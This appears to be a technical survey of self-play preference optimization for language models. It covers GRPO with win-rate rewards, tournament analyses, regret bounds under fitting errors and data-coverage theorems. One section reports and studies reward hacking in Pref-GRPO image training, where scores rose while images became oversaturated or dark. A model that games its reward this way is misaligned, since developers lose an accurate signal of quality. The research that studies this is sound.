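The queue reduces sampling because each update needs only one new trajectory, but it makes the opponent slightly out of date. In the linear approximation of the running example with η = 0.1, the divergence from the minimax winner grows by about 6% per circuit when the opponent is the current policy. It roughly doubles per circuit when the opponent is the average of the previous ten policies.

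The queue doesn't work when prompts vary. A judge can't sensibly compare an answer about tax law with a recipe, and a separate queue for each prompt would be empty the first time the prompt came up and out of date the next time. In this setting, Swamy and colleagues therefore score each response against fresh responses to the same prompt.

### GRPO with win rates

Most recent work combines this scoring rule with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO draws K responses to a prompt and gives each an *advantage*, a number that says how strongly to raise or lower its probability. With win rates as rewards,

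w_i = (number of the other K − 1 responses that y_i beats) / (K − 1),

A_i = ( w_i − mean(w) ) / std(w),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training raises the probability of each token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative, with the same kind of limit on each update as in PPO.

GRPO usually needs the group's mean reward to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. When the rewards are win rates within the group, the mean is always 1/2 and carries no information, because each comparison has one winner and so the K win rates add up to K/2.

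### What does this training maximize?

The policy's expected reward is its win rate against itself, which is 1/2 for every policy. That expected reward has zero gradient everywhere, so training cannot work by maximizing it.

Training still moves because it follows only part of the gradient. A change in the policy changes both sides of the comparison, the response and its opponents. At π_θ = π_t, the two effects cancel:

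∇_θ P(π_θ ≻ π_t) + ∇_θ P(π_t ≻ π_θ) = 0.

Reinforcement learning programs treat the rewards as fixed numbers, so they compute only the first term. In the running example, if we move one percentage point of the uniform policy's probability from A to B, the new policy's win rate against the old one rises from 50% to about 50.07%, because B does better than A against a uniform opponent. The new policy's win rate against itself stays at exactly 50%.

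The update is therefore a step in a game, an improvement against the opponent of the moment, and not ascent on an objective.

### GRPO as a tournament

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, analyze this situation for any reward that depends on the rest of the group. They mostly consider GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For each response y they define two quantities:

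- own(y), the reward that y can expect for itself;
- ext(y), the total reward that the other K − 1 responses can expect when y is in their group.

The expected update then points in the direction

g_α = E[ ( own(y) + α ext(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ].

The true gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1. With a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, as in REINFORCE, α is 0. With GRPO, α is −1/(K − 1), because a response that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward. GRPO therefore trains each response to score above the average of the others in a zero-sum tournament.

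For win rates, own(y) is the reward r_t(y), and ext(y) is K/2 − r_t(y) because the group's rewards always sum to K/2. When α = 1, the r_t(y) terms cancel and leave a constant, which confirms that the true gradient is zero. Under GRPO, r_t(y) has weight 1 − α = K/(K − 1), so Gao and colleagues say that GRPO amplifies a term that cannot change the group's average reward.

The factor has no effect when win rates are the only reward. GRPO's expected update is then (K − 1) times g_α, so the amplification cancels and the update exactly equals REINFORCE's, as it must if the group mean is always 1/2. Gao and colleagues therefore classify win rates as harmless on their own.

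The factor matters when designers add another reward, such as a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. GRPO with K = 4 multiplies the bonus by 2/3 and the win rates by 4/3, compared with an update that holds the other responses fixed. Win rates therefore count twice as much relative to the bonus as the designer specified. With K = 8 they count 1.33 times as much, and with K = 2 the bonus has no effect.

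Gao and colleagues generalize this in a proposition on pairwise rewards. They split the reward that y earns from meeting y' into a symmetric part, which both responses receive, and an antisymmetric part, which one gains and the other loses. The true gradient contains only the symmetric part, while the GRPO update contains only the antisymmetric part when K = 2 and a mix of the two for larger groups. A preference function is the constant 1/2 plus the antisymmetric part P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, so all its information about which response is preferred is in the part that the true gradient omits. They also prove that an update containing this part is generally not the gradient of any function of the policy.

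Their proposed correction, Team-GRPO, restores α = 1. It works well for diversity rewards, but with win rates and groups of three or more, it would give every response an advantage of exactly zero. A preference game needs the tournament that they identify as a fault for diversity rewards.

Another proposition identifies the *fixed points*, the policies that the expected update leaves unchanged. For a policy that stores a separate number for each possible response, these are the policies under which every response with nonzero probability has the same value of own(y) + α ext(y). With win rates, each of those responses must win half the time against the policy. The running example has four fixed points: the minimax winner and the three policies that always give one response. "Always B" is a fixed point only because training never samples A. Near that point, if A has any probability, its reward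 is about 0.6 and its probability grows.

For two symmetric rewards, a diversity bonus and a reward for matching a target distribution, Gao and colleagues find a function that the update climbs, so they can predict where training ends. They tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model choosing among four answers of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With a diversity bonus and K = 4, they predicted that GRPO would put 87.5% on the best answer and Team-GRPO 53.7%. The trained models reached 87.8% and 53.2%. This is strong evidence for the decomposition, but none of their training runs used win rates. With win rates there is generally no function to climb, and we can't tell from the fixed points alone whether training reaches them.

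### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses are ranked so that each beats all those below it, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.373. A judge that returns probabilities might give the same ranking but prefer the better response in each pair by only 55% to 45%.

| Response | Strong preferences: win rate | Advantage | Weak preferences: win rate | Advantage |
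|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1.34 | 0.550 | 1.34 |
| Second | 0.667 | 0.45 | 0.517 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.333 | −0.45 | 0.483 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.34 | 0.450 | −1.34 |

The two prompts produce identical advantages, although the preferences are ten times stronger for the first. An exponential-weights update would move the best and worst responses apart by η for the first prompt and by 0.1η for the second. Dividing by the standard deviation is like using a learning rate of 2.7η for the first prompt and 27η for the second.

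The regret bound doesn't cover a learning rate that varies this way. The problem is worst near a mixed minimax winner, where all rewards approach 1/2. An exponential-weights step then shrinks towards zero, but the normalized step stays the same size, so the policy overshoots. Gao and colleagues found that the division can also change where training ends up. In their four-answer test with K = 4, the division lowered the best answer's share from 87.8% to 69.5%.

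The effect is different when the judge returns only a winner. If the better response has a 55% chance of winning each comparison, the win rates in a single group can suggest a much stronger preference. Even if every verdict were a coin flip, a group of four would have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in three cases out of eight. But the winners change from group to group, so the effects of weak preferences mostly cancel over many groups. With two responses, the standard deviation of the win rates is always 1/2, so dividing by it just doubles the step.

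If the judge always picks the majority's favorite, a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. This turns the running example into rock-paper-scissors, whose solution is to play A, B and C a third of the time each, instead of 40%, 40% and 20%.

Even without the division, the basic gradient step differs from exponential weights because common responses receive more updates. Suppose the policy is 10% A, 80% B and 10% C, with rewards of 0.560, 0.510 and 0.360, so the average reward is 0.500. Exponential weights raises A's probability relative to B's because A has the higher reward. If the policy stores one number (a logit) per response, the gradient step raises A's logit by 0.1 × (0.560 − 0.500) = 0.006 units and B's by 0.8 × (0.510 − 0.500) = 0.008 units, so B's probability rises relative to A's. The natural policy gradient corrects for this, but GRPO does not.

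### Do win rates reduce reward hacking?

The most direct test of win rates against scores comes from image generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt, in *Pref-GRPO*. Using scores from a reward model led to *reward hacking*, in which the score keeps rising while the images get worse. Images became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps with the reward model HPSv2, and unnaturally dark with UnifiedReward.

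Pref-GRPO argues that dividing by the standard deviation is a problem because reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and the division turns these tiny differences into large advantages. It instead has a pairwise judge compare every two images in the group and uses each image's win rate as its reward.

Any improvement from using a pairwise judge might come from better judgments rather than from the use of win rates, so Wang and colleagues added a control. They scored each image with UnifiedReward as before, then compared the scores in pairs and trained on the resulting win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval, in the table, measure how well images match their prompts.

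| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

When the rewards were win rates computed from the same scores, the drift towards dark images was much weaker, but the benchmark gain was small. Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than training on scores. The switch to win rates accounts for 0.70 of those points, and the change of judge accounts for the rest.

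The evidence on hacking is a set of sample images rather than a measured rate. The table gives one number per method, with no spread across runs. The benchmarks don't reflect the hacking either, since the model trained directly on scores beats the original on every measure in the table.

The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because Pref-GRPO divides by the standard deviation too, which gives both kinds of reward a standard deviation of 1. If the score differences are noise, so is the ranking, and the resulting advantages are just as large. Win rates do change how outliers are treated. In a group of eight, one image with an unusually high score can have an advantage of up to 2.65, whereas the top image in a strict ranking always gets 1.53. This may matter if hacked images are the ones with extreme scores.

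The control also can't show that hacking would not appear later. Win rates computed from scores have no cycles, and the image with the highest score still beats every other. The best policy is therefore the same as when the score is the reward, and it still reflects the reward model's flaws. Win rates may only delay its discovery. They don't seem to weaken optimization of the score, since the model trained on win rates ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained to maximize it. *GOPO* (2026), which trains on ranked rewards for open-ended text, also reports higher rewards than GRPO throughout training.

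Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the pairwise judge's verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. The theory predicts this robustness, because random flips move every win rate 20% closer to 1/2, which slows learning but leaves the minimax winner unchanged. A consistent bias in the judge could change the winner.

Comparing images takes longer than scoring them, but the time grows by a smaller factor than the number of judge calls. With eight images per group, a training step needed 112 judge calls for comparisons instead of 32 for scores, and the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds. With sixteen images per group, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

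### Open-ended text

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) report the same weakness of single scores in language-model agents, which they trained for travel planning, research reports and writing. When they scored the same group of answers repeatedly, the noise in the scores was about as large as the differences between answers. They therefore have the judge compare answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and report substantially better results than GRPO with single scores.

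One paper treats the win rate over all pairs as the gold standard but uses a knockout tournament for training, on the grounds that comparing every pair takes too many comparisons. The agent first produces one answer by always choosing the most likely token. Comparisons with this answer determine the seeding, so that strong answers don't eliminate each other early. For 16 answers, the whole procedure takes 30 comparisons instead of 120.

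Knockout ranks can reward answers differently from win rates, however. If three answers form a cycle of decisive preferences, each wins one of its two comparisons, so their win rates are equal and the policy does not change. A knockout still produces a winner, which depends on the seeding. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on this method and spaces the rewards evenly by rank, so a group of four always gets 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

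Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt, and changed only how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. The scores below are from Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.13.

| Reward | After first pass over the data | After second pass |
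|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Scores on a list of criteria | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

With ordinary GRPO, the model got worse in the second pass when trained on either kind of absolute score, but kept improving when trained on win rates. GDPO, a variant of GRPO that also uses scores on the criteria, reached 50.71, so absolute scores can match win rates when the algorithm handles them differently.

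The advantage of tournaments over plain win rates is less certain. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, whose first-pass scores ranged from 41.17 to 52.28 with no clear pattern, so picking the best one overstates the method's advantage. The same 72-billion-parameter model was the judge in both training and these evaluations, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge.

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models at a China Telecom laboratory to play fictional characters. A judge compares each response with one other from its group, in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, both responses are left out of training. Longer winning responses get a smaller reward, to offset judges' preference for length, and a separate reward encourages diversity.

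When Cao and colleagues replaced the pairwise reward with single scores, the rating for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. The diversity reward was still active and apparently outweighed the single scores, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of removing the pairwise reward. Without the diversity reward, their 3-billion-parameter model reached 4.88 with ordinary GRPO on single scores and 4.97 with the pairwise reward. General answer quality fell from 3.11 before training to 2.51 with ordinary GRPO and 2.60 with their full method.

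## What is left of the guarantee when the policy is a neural network?

The regret bound for self-play assumes exact updates, which a language model trained on a limited sample can only approximate. A weaker bound still holds, with an extra term for the fitting errors. That term can be small for opponents whose responses resemble the training data and very large for others.

The theorem that Swamy and colleagues proved, combined with exponential weights, relies on four conditions that a network doesn't meet:

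- Every update is exact. A network takes a limited number of gradient steps on a limited number of samples, so it lands somewhere near the target policy.
- The set of policies is convex. The win rate is linear in the probabilities but not in a network's parameters, and no general theorem shows that gradient descent on the parameters is no-regret.
- The update controls each response's probability separately. In a network all texts share the same parameters, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers and of answers to other prompts.
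- The output is the mixture of all the policies from the run, not the last one alone.

Even if developers did deploy the mixture, inexact updates and shared parameters would still weaken the guarantee.

### How fitting errors add up

Suppose that in round t the network's log-ratio misses its target by e_t(y):

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η r_t(y) − log Z_t + e_t(y).

We can move the error inside the reward:

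log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η [ r_t(y) + e_t(y)/η ] − log Z_t.

An inexact step on the true reward r_t is therefore an exact exponential-weights step on a slightly wrong reward, r_t + e_t/η. The regret bound holds for any sequence of rewards, including wrong ones. Applying it here gives, for any opponent p,

P(p ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ KL(p ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + ηR²/8 + (1/(ηT)) Σ_t ( E_{π_t}[e_t] − E_p[e_t] ).

R bounds the range of the wrong rewards and equals 1 if there are no errors. E_{π_t}[e_t] is the average error on the policy's own responses, and E_p[e_t] is the average error on the opponent's. When p is the best opponent, the left-hand side is the mixture's exploitability. Gao and colleagues use the same technique to analyze their regression method, REBEL.

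The new term is positive when training raises the probability of the opponent's responses by less than it should, relative to the policy's own responses. An error that is the same for every response cancels out.

Because the errors are divided by η, smaller steps need more accurate fits. With a good starting model, η = 0.04 and 23,000 rounds, exact updates guarantee a margin of 0.01 against opponents that raise no probability more than 100-fold. If the network leaves the opponent's responses 0.1% less likely than it should in each round, the bound rises by 0.001/0.04 = 0.025, to 0.035. Limiting the increase to 0.01 would require keeping the average error in the log-ratio below 0.0004. For a text of 500 tokens, that is less than a millionth per token if the token errors all have the same sign.

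A larger step size η reduces the error term but increases ηR²/8. If the error is δ in every round and R stays near 1, the best step size is η = √(8δ), and the bound never falls below √(δ/2), however long training runs. For δ = 0.001, this minimum is 0.022.

Errors that change sign at random from round to round mostly cancel, so the harm comes mainly from persistent errors. But the best opponent is the one that does best against the finished mixture, and that choice favors opponents whose responses the errors happened to make less probable.

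The term ηR²/8 is pessimistic because R covers every possible text. A single text whose log-ratio is off by 4 would make R about 100 and the term about 50. The exact version of the inequality replaces ηR²/8 with the average of KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})/η, which developers can estimate from the policy's own samples. They can't estimate E_p[e_t] this way, because it depends on responses that the policy may almost never produce. The loss hardly constrains the network on those responses, so the error there depends on how the network generalizes.

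### A network that can't tell two responses apart

In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%. Suppose the network can't distinguish A from C, so training always changes their probabilities by the same factor. If training starts from the uniform policy, A and C always have equal probabilities.

The best fit gives A and C the average of their two targets. B's reward exceeds the average reward of A and C by 0.05 whatever the current policy is, so B gains on them in every round. After 100 rounds with η = 2, the policy answers B 99.99% of the time. An opponent that always answers A beats it 60% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.10. The uniform policy it started from had an exploitability of only 0.033. The network could also have represented a policy of 20% A, 60% B and 20% C, which has an exploitability of 0.02.

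Self-play solved a smaller game here, in which both players are limited to policies that give A and C equally often. "Always B" is the minimax winner of that game, since B beats an even mixture of A and C 55% of the time. The errors on A and C are equal and opposite, so they cancel for any opponent with the same limitation, but not for one that answers only A.

By round 100 the fitted reward for A is 0.15 too low, but the training loss doesn't show this because the policy now samples A so rarely that the typical error on its own samples is only 0.0014.

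### Theorems that assume the network can match the target

The simplest way to deal with the error term is to assume that it is zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap of SPPO's mixture falls as 1/√T if the regression problem is *realizable*, meaning that the network can match the exact update, and if training finds the best fit to a loss containing the true win rates. Together these assumptions make every e_t zero, so the result is the same as for exact updates.

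Realizability demands more of a language model than it may seem to. Any distribution over texts can in principle come from a model that writes one token at a time, but the probability of each token must reflect how the whole response will turn out. Wu and colleagues derive the relation. For a partial response s, let

V(s) = (1/η) log E[ exp(η r_t(y)) ],

where the average is over the ways π_t might complete s. For small η this is roughly the expected win rate of the finished response. The exact update multiplies the probability of the next token by exp(η [V(s with that token) − V(s)]). The network must therefore be able to predict, from the opening words onwards, how each choice of token changes the response's chances against the current policy.

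Even with realizability, the theorem guarantees little for a short run. DNO's main experiments had three rounds. With T = 3 and the best η, the bound for exact updates is √(4.6/6), or 0.88, against opponents that raise no probability more than 100-fold. Exploitability can never exceed 0.5, so this bound rules nothing out.

Rosset and colleagues also assume realizability for DNO, but they allow for limited data. Write π°_{t+1} for the exact update of π_t, and π_{t+1} for the policy that the regression actually finds. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

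E_x[ TV(π_{t+1}, π°_{t+1})² ] ≤ O( C_t R_max² log(|Π|/δ) / N ).

- TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses.
- N is the number of training pairs in the round.
- |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent.
- R_max limits the log-ratio between any of these policies and the current one, for every response.
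- C_t is the *concentrability coefficient*. To compute it, draw one response from π°_{t+1} and another from π_{t+1}, and take the average squared error in the difference of their log-ratios. Then divide by the same average over the training pairs.

C_t measures how much worse the fit is on responses the updated policy is likely to produce than on the training data. It is close to 1 when both training responses come from π_t and the step is small. The exact update makes no response more than exp(η/2) times as likely as before, so if the learned policy is close to the exact update, C_t is at most about exp(η), or 1.04 for η = 0.04. Rosset and colleagues offer this as a theoretical reason to train on the policy's own samples. The argument fails for the very large steps that DNO-Prct's settings imply, because a bound of exp(100) is too large to be useful.

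The sample size is also a problem if we take the formula literally. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the size used in DNO's experiments, can represent up to 2^(112 billion) policies, a number whose logarithm is about 78 billion. The last round had about 50,000 new pairs. Even if C_t and R_max were both 1, the right-hand side would be over a million, but a squared total variation distance is at most 1. Counting policies is a crude measure of complexity, though, and brief fine-tuning can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

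Theorem 1 covers a single round. For the whole run, Rosset and colleagues write that they "expect" the total variation errors to be additive on top of Swamy and colleagues' guarantee, but don't prove this.

The network that confuses A with C suggests why a proof would need something more. With small steps, its total variation errors sum to about 0.6 over the entire run, however long, so their average tends to zero, yet its exploitability tends to 0.10. The network violates realizability, so it is not a counterexample to Theorem 1, but it shows that a policy can stay very close to its exact update in total variation in every round while an opponent's rare responses fall further and further behind. Concentrability doesn't prevent this, because C_t concerns coverage of the next policy, not of the opponents.

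### Carrying the errors through every round

Gao and colleagues do account for regression errors over the whole run. They assume a bound on the error rather than realizability: in every round, the regression has a mean squared error of at most ε on fresh pairs, with one response drawn from π_t and the other from a distribution μ. The error is in the units of the reward, so it is the difference between the fitted and the true gap in win rates.

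Each response in the pair has its own role in the proof. The one from π_t keeps the fit accurate on the policy's own responses, which controls E_{π_t}[e_t]. The one from μ does the same for opponents that resemble μ, which controls E_p[e_t]. Converted from payoffs between −1 and 1 to win probabilities, the result for general preferences is

exploitability of the mixture ≤ A √(ln N / T) + √(10 C ε),

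where N is now the number of possible responses. A limits the size of the fitted rewards and is about 1 when the fits are good, but like R it must hold for every text. C is the largest factor by which any opponent's probability for a response exceeds the probability under μ.

The regression error's contribution stays constant as the number of rounds grows. This is consistent with the division by η above, because a fixed error in the reward corresponds to a log-ratio error proportional to η. This assumes that smaller steps come with proportionally smaller errors.

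Taken over all opponents, C is too large to be useful for language models. It is at least N, because the opponents include one that always gives the response least likely under μ. Gao and colleagues' proof also gives a more useful bound for each opponent, with a C that depends only on that opponent. If an opponent makes no response more than 100 times as likely as μ does, C is at most 100. For the regression to add no more than 0.01, its typical error must then be below 0.0003. Estimating even one win rate that accurately from yes-or-no verdicts takes about 2.5 million comparisons, so the network would have to combine evidence from many prompts. The factor of 10 comes from loose inequalities, so the true requirement may be milder.

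Unfamiliar opponents raise the requirements much more here than in the bound for exact updates. If the factor by which opponents favor a response rises from 100 to a million, the number of rounds triples, because it depends on the factor's logarithm. But the regression must become 100 times as accurate, because the error term depends on the factor's square root.

For a fixed reward, Gao and colleagues prove a similar bound in which μ needs to cover only the policy that one hopes to match, such as the best one. They cite a proof that covering only the solution is not enough in a two-player game. To know that a policy is unbeaten, one needs to know how the other responses do against it. They conjecture that general preferences require the stronger condition, and leave open exactly what coverage is necessary.

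In most of their experiments, μ is the current policy, so the coefficient C changes during training and can grow as fast as the error shrinks. For the network that can't tell A from C, ε falls towards zero as A becomes rare, but the coefficient C is one divided by A's probability, so the product of ε and the coefficient stays near 0.09. The bound is then about 0.95, which is too large to rule anything out. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing one response as the best of five samples, so that the data cover better opponents. This can make a response at most five times as likely as it is under the policy.

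The assumption of a small ε also conflicts with the settings people use. In one experiment with a fixed reward model, Gao and colleagues set η to a million in the first iteration, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. If training moves two responses' log-ratios 10 apart, dividing by a million gives a fitted reward difference of 0.00001, so by this measure the regression explains almost none of the difference in reward.

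We can get around this because the η in the derivation need not be the number in the training code. We can pick any η, keep it the same for all rounds, and count any difference between the log-ratio gaps and η times the win-rate gaps as error. If the log-ratio gaps are typically about twice the win-rate gaps, the run is an approximate self-play run with η = 2. We then need to measure whether the remaining errors are small.

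### When more data can't remove the error

With enough data, a realizable regression becomes as accurate as we like. Under *misspecification*, no setting of the parameters matches the target, so some error remains however much data there is. For preference games, the accumulation bound implies that if the fitted win rates are never off by more than ζ for any response, the error term is at most 2ζ. In the example with A and C, the errors approach 0.15, so the term could reach 0.30, while the actual exploitability is 0.10.

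Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, obtain a different dependence on ζ for fixed rewards with a KL penalty of strength τ. Their learner fits a reward model that may be wrong by up to ζ on any input. The regret of this learner is at most of order

(1/τ) [ d log(M T/δ) + T ζ² ],

where M is the number of reward models in the class, d measures how hard the class is to explore, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Divided by T, the term with d vanishes in the long run if d grows slowly enough, and a loss of about ζ²/τ per round remains.

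The error is squared because the penalty makes the objective curved near its maximum. A policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong reward is slightly off the peak, where the slope is almost zero. Squaring the error helps only if the penalty is strong compared with the error. Ignoring constants, ζ = 0.05 leaves a loss of about 0.025 when τ = 0.1, but about 0.25 when τ = 0.01.

The result doesn't carry over directly to self-play, because the reward in a preference game changes with the policy. Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work. Their learner also uses an exact formula, not a policy network, to compute its policy from the fitted reward, so the misspecification is in the reward model. The main version of the learner needs the value of ζ in advance to set how much it explores.

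### Gradient steps on the parameters

Tiapkin and colleagues instead analyze training directly on the parameters, without splitting it into rounds of regression. They study preference games with a KL penalty of strength β. In each step of their self-play policy gradient, the model samples pairs of its own responses, gets a preference judgment on each pair, and moves its parameters along the gradient with the opponent held fixed.

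The win rate as a function of a network's parameters can have plateaus and local optima, so convergence needs an extra assumption. Tiapkin and colleagues use an approximate *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality*:

2m × exploitability ≤ ‖gradient‖² + ε_PL.

Here exploitability refers to the game with the penalty. The inequality means that if the gradient is nearly zero, the policy must be nearly unexploitable, apart from an allowance ε_PL for what the network can't represent. Two further constants, G and L, limit how fast the policy and the gradient can change as the parameters move. If βm ≥ G², then with exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), the exploitability of the current policy after t steps is at most

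(1 − m/(4L))^t × initial exploitability + O(ε_PL/m).

This guarantee applies to the final network, so no mixture is needed. The approximation error sets a floor but doesn't grow over time. That floor can be high, because if training stops where the gradient is zero but an opponent still wins, ε_PL must be at least 2m times the exploitability there.

The condition βm ≥ G² arises because each step of self-play changes the opponent, and therefore the value of the best reply to it, whereas in ordinary optimization the best achievable value is fixed. The penalty must be strong enough to keep this shift smaller than the progress made. With sampled verdicts, the shift also adds noise, and in the proof the batch size grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the simplest case, with one parameter per response and a single prompt, the number of comparisons needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows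 as 1/ε². With many prompts, it grows as 1/ε⁴ under the weaker of the two assumptions about the reference policy. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 1% would take 10,000 comparisons in the first case and 100 million in the second.

The second penalty in Tiapkin and colleagues' proximal-point version removes the condition on β, but their proof still requires the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. They verify the inequality when each response has its own parameter and, more generally, when every direction in parameter space changes the policy noticeably and the parameters can represent the relevant rewards. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't meet the general condition. In their attention layers, for example, rescaling one matrix and undoing the change in the next leaves every output the same. The general condition is sufficient but not necessary, so convergence may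 still occur.

Their simulations suggest the instability is real. They trained small networks on a game with randomly drawn contexts and preferences that no score can express, and averaged the results over 25 runs. Exploitability went up and down during training for all the older methods, including EGPO, whose extra look-ahead step guarantees steady convergence when the updates are exact. Nash Prox, the practical proximal-point method, did best.

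The results differ in which problem they cover and in what error they allow.

| Result | Problem | Error allowed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO's theorem | Preference game | None | Mixture approaches a minimax winner |
| DNO's Theorem 1 | Preference game | Limited data, realizable target | One round ends near its exact update |
| REBEL, basic version | Fixed reward | Regression error ε | Some policy in the run nearly matches any policy the data cover |
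| REBEL, general preferences | Preference game | Regression error ε | Mixture loses little to opponents the data cover |
| Self-play policy gradient | Preference game with KL penalty | ε_PL, plus sampling noise | Final policy is nearly unexploitable, down to a floor |
| Hong and colleagues | Fixed reward with KL penalty | Reward model wrong by up to ζ | Average regret of about ζ²/τ |

### Does it help that each policy beats the last?

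Rosset and colleagues justify deploying a single policy by monotonic improvement. When a step is exact, the new policy beats the previous one by at least KL(π°_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η. They argue that a sufficiently accurate regression preserves monotonic improvement.

Total variation distance is the right measure of error here, because replacing π°_{t+1} with the learned policy changes the win rate against any opponent by at most the total variation distance between the two policies. The learned policy therefore still beats its predecessor if that distance is smaller than the margin by which the exact step's win rate exceeds 50%. This margin may be tiny. In the running example with η = 2, the first step wins 50.15% of comparisons, so a total variation error of 0.0015 could cancel the improvement. Measuring a win rate to within 0.0015 takes over 100,000 yes-or-no comparisons.

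If the reward is fixed and each policy has a higher average reward than the last, training can never return to an earlier policy. Win rates don't put policies in order like this, so a sequence in which each policy beats the one before it can return to the first policy.

For three responses in a cycle, we can say exactly when this happens. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C", with the minimax winner inside. The size of the margin between two policies is proportional to the area of the triangle they form with the minimax winner. A policy beats those it leads by less than half a turn around the minimax winner, measured in the direction of the cycle, and loses to those it leads by more than half a turn.

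With η = 2, a policy near the minimax winner takes about 35 rounds to circle it once. Each new policy beats the previous 17 or so and loses to the 17 or so before those. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will see a win every time, even though the policy is spiraling away from the minimax winner.

Comparing the newest model with all earlier ones would reveal such a cycle once training had gone more than halfway around it. DNO's three-round runs may be too short for that. Rosset and colleagues instead suggest choosing the best policy on validation data, but if the validation opponent is one fixed model, this only identifies the policy that does best against that model.

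## What data does self-play need when the preference function must be learned?

The guarantees so far mostly assume that the learner can find out how often any response beats any other. In practice, it must estimate these win rates from a limited number of comparisons. With *fixed data*, people have labeled all the pairs before training starts. With *new data*, the learner samples responses during training and sends them to the judge, so it learns only about the responses it samples.

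One inequality applies to both settings. Let P̂ be the fitted preference function and π̂ a policy that solves the game exactly under P̂. No opponent p beats π̂ more than half the time under P̂, so

P(p ≻ π̂) − 1/2 ≤ P(p ≻ π̂) − P̂(p ≻ π̂).

An opponent's true advantage is therefore at most the model's average error on comparisons between the opponent's responses and the policy's. The learner can keep its own responses close to the data, but not the opponent's.

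### One good policy is enough when a reward exists

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well data from a policy π_ref cover another policy π by

C(π) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ].

DNO's concentrability coefficient is a similar measure for a single update. If π_ref gives a particular response 1% of the time, a policy that always gives that response has C = 100.

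A method called χPO has a proven guarantee for Bradley-Terry preferences. For any policy π, if the method's penalty is set to suit π, training on n comparisons gives a policy whose average reward is at most about √(C(π)/n) below that of π, up to logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Because C(π) depends only on how well the data cover π, the data need to cover only one good policy.

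The method relies on *pessimism*, which means penalizing responses that the data cover poorly. A fitted reward can be far too high for a rare response, and plain maximization favors such overestimated responses. The typical error under π grows as √C(π), so a penalty has to grow at least that fast to cancel it. KL divergence grows too slowly. For a policy that always gives a one-in-10,000 response, √C is 100 but the KL divergence is 9.2. χPO adds the χ² divergence, which grows in proportion to C.

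A pessimistic learner may miss an excellent response that isn't in the data. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the learner will match policies that the data cover.

In a test on summarization with a weak penalty and four passes over the data, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons with a baseline, while DPO, which has only the KL penalty, won 0.5%.

### Two games that produce the same data

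The guarantee has no counterpart in preference games. Huang and colleagues prove this with two games over the same four responses, called W, X, Y and Z here. W, X and Y tie with one another in both games, which differ only in how these three do against Z. The data contain equal shares of W and X, and no Y or Z.

| Response | Share of the data | Win rate against Z, first game | Win rate against Z, second game |
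|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| X | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Y | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Always W" solves the first game and "always X" solves the second, because W loses to nothing in the first and X loses to nothing in the second. The data cover both policies well, since neither gives any response more than twice as often as the data do, which makes the theorem's coverage constant 2. But every comparison in the data is a tie in both games, so the learner can't determine which policy to choose, even from infinitely many comparisons.

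No compromise works in both games. The best one is 50% X, 25% Y and 25% Z, and in each game some opponent beats it 62.5% of the time. The published theorem gives a weaker bound, a duality gap of at least 1/8 with payoffs from −1 to 1, which corresponds to an opponent that wins 53.1% of the time. The theorem holds for any algorithm and any amount of data, even if the learner is told that one of these two games is the true one.

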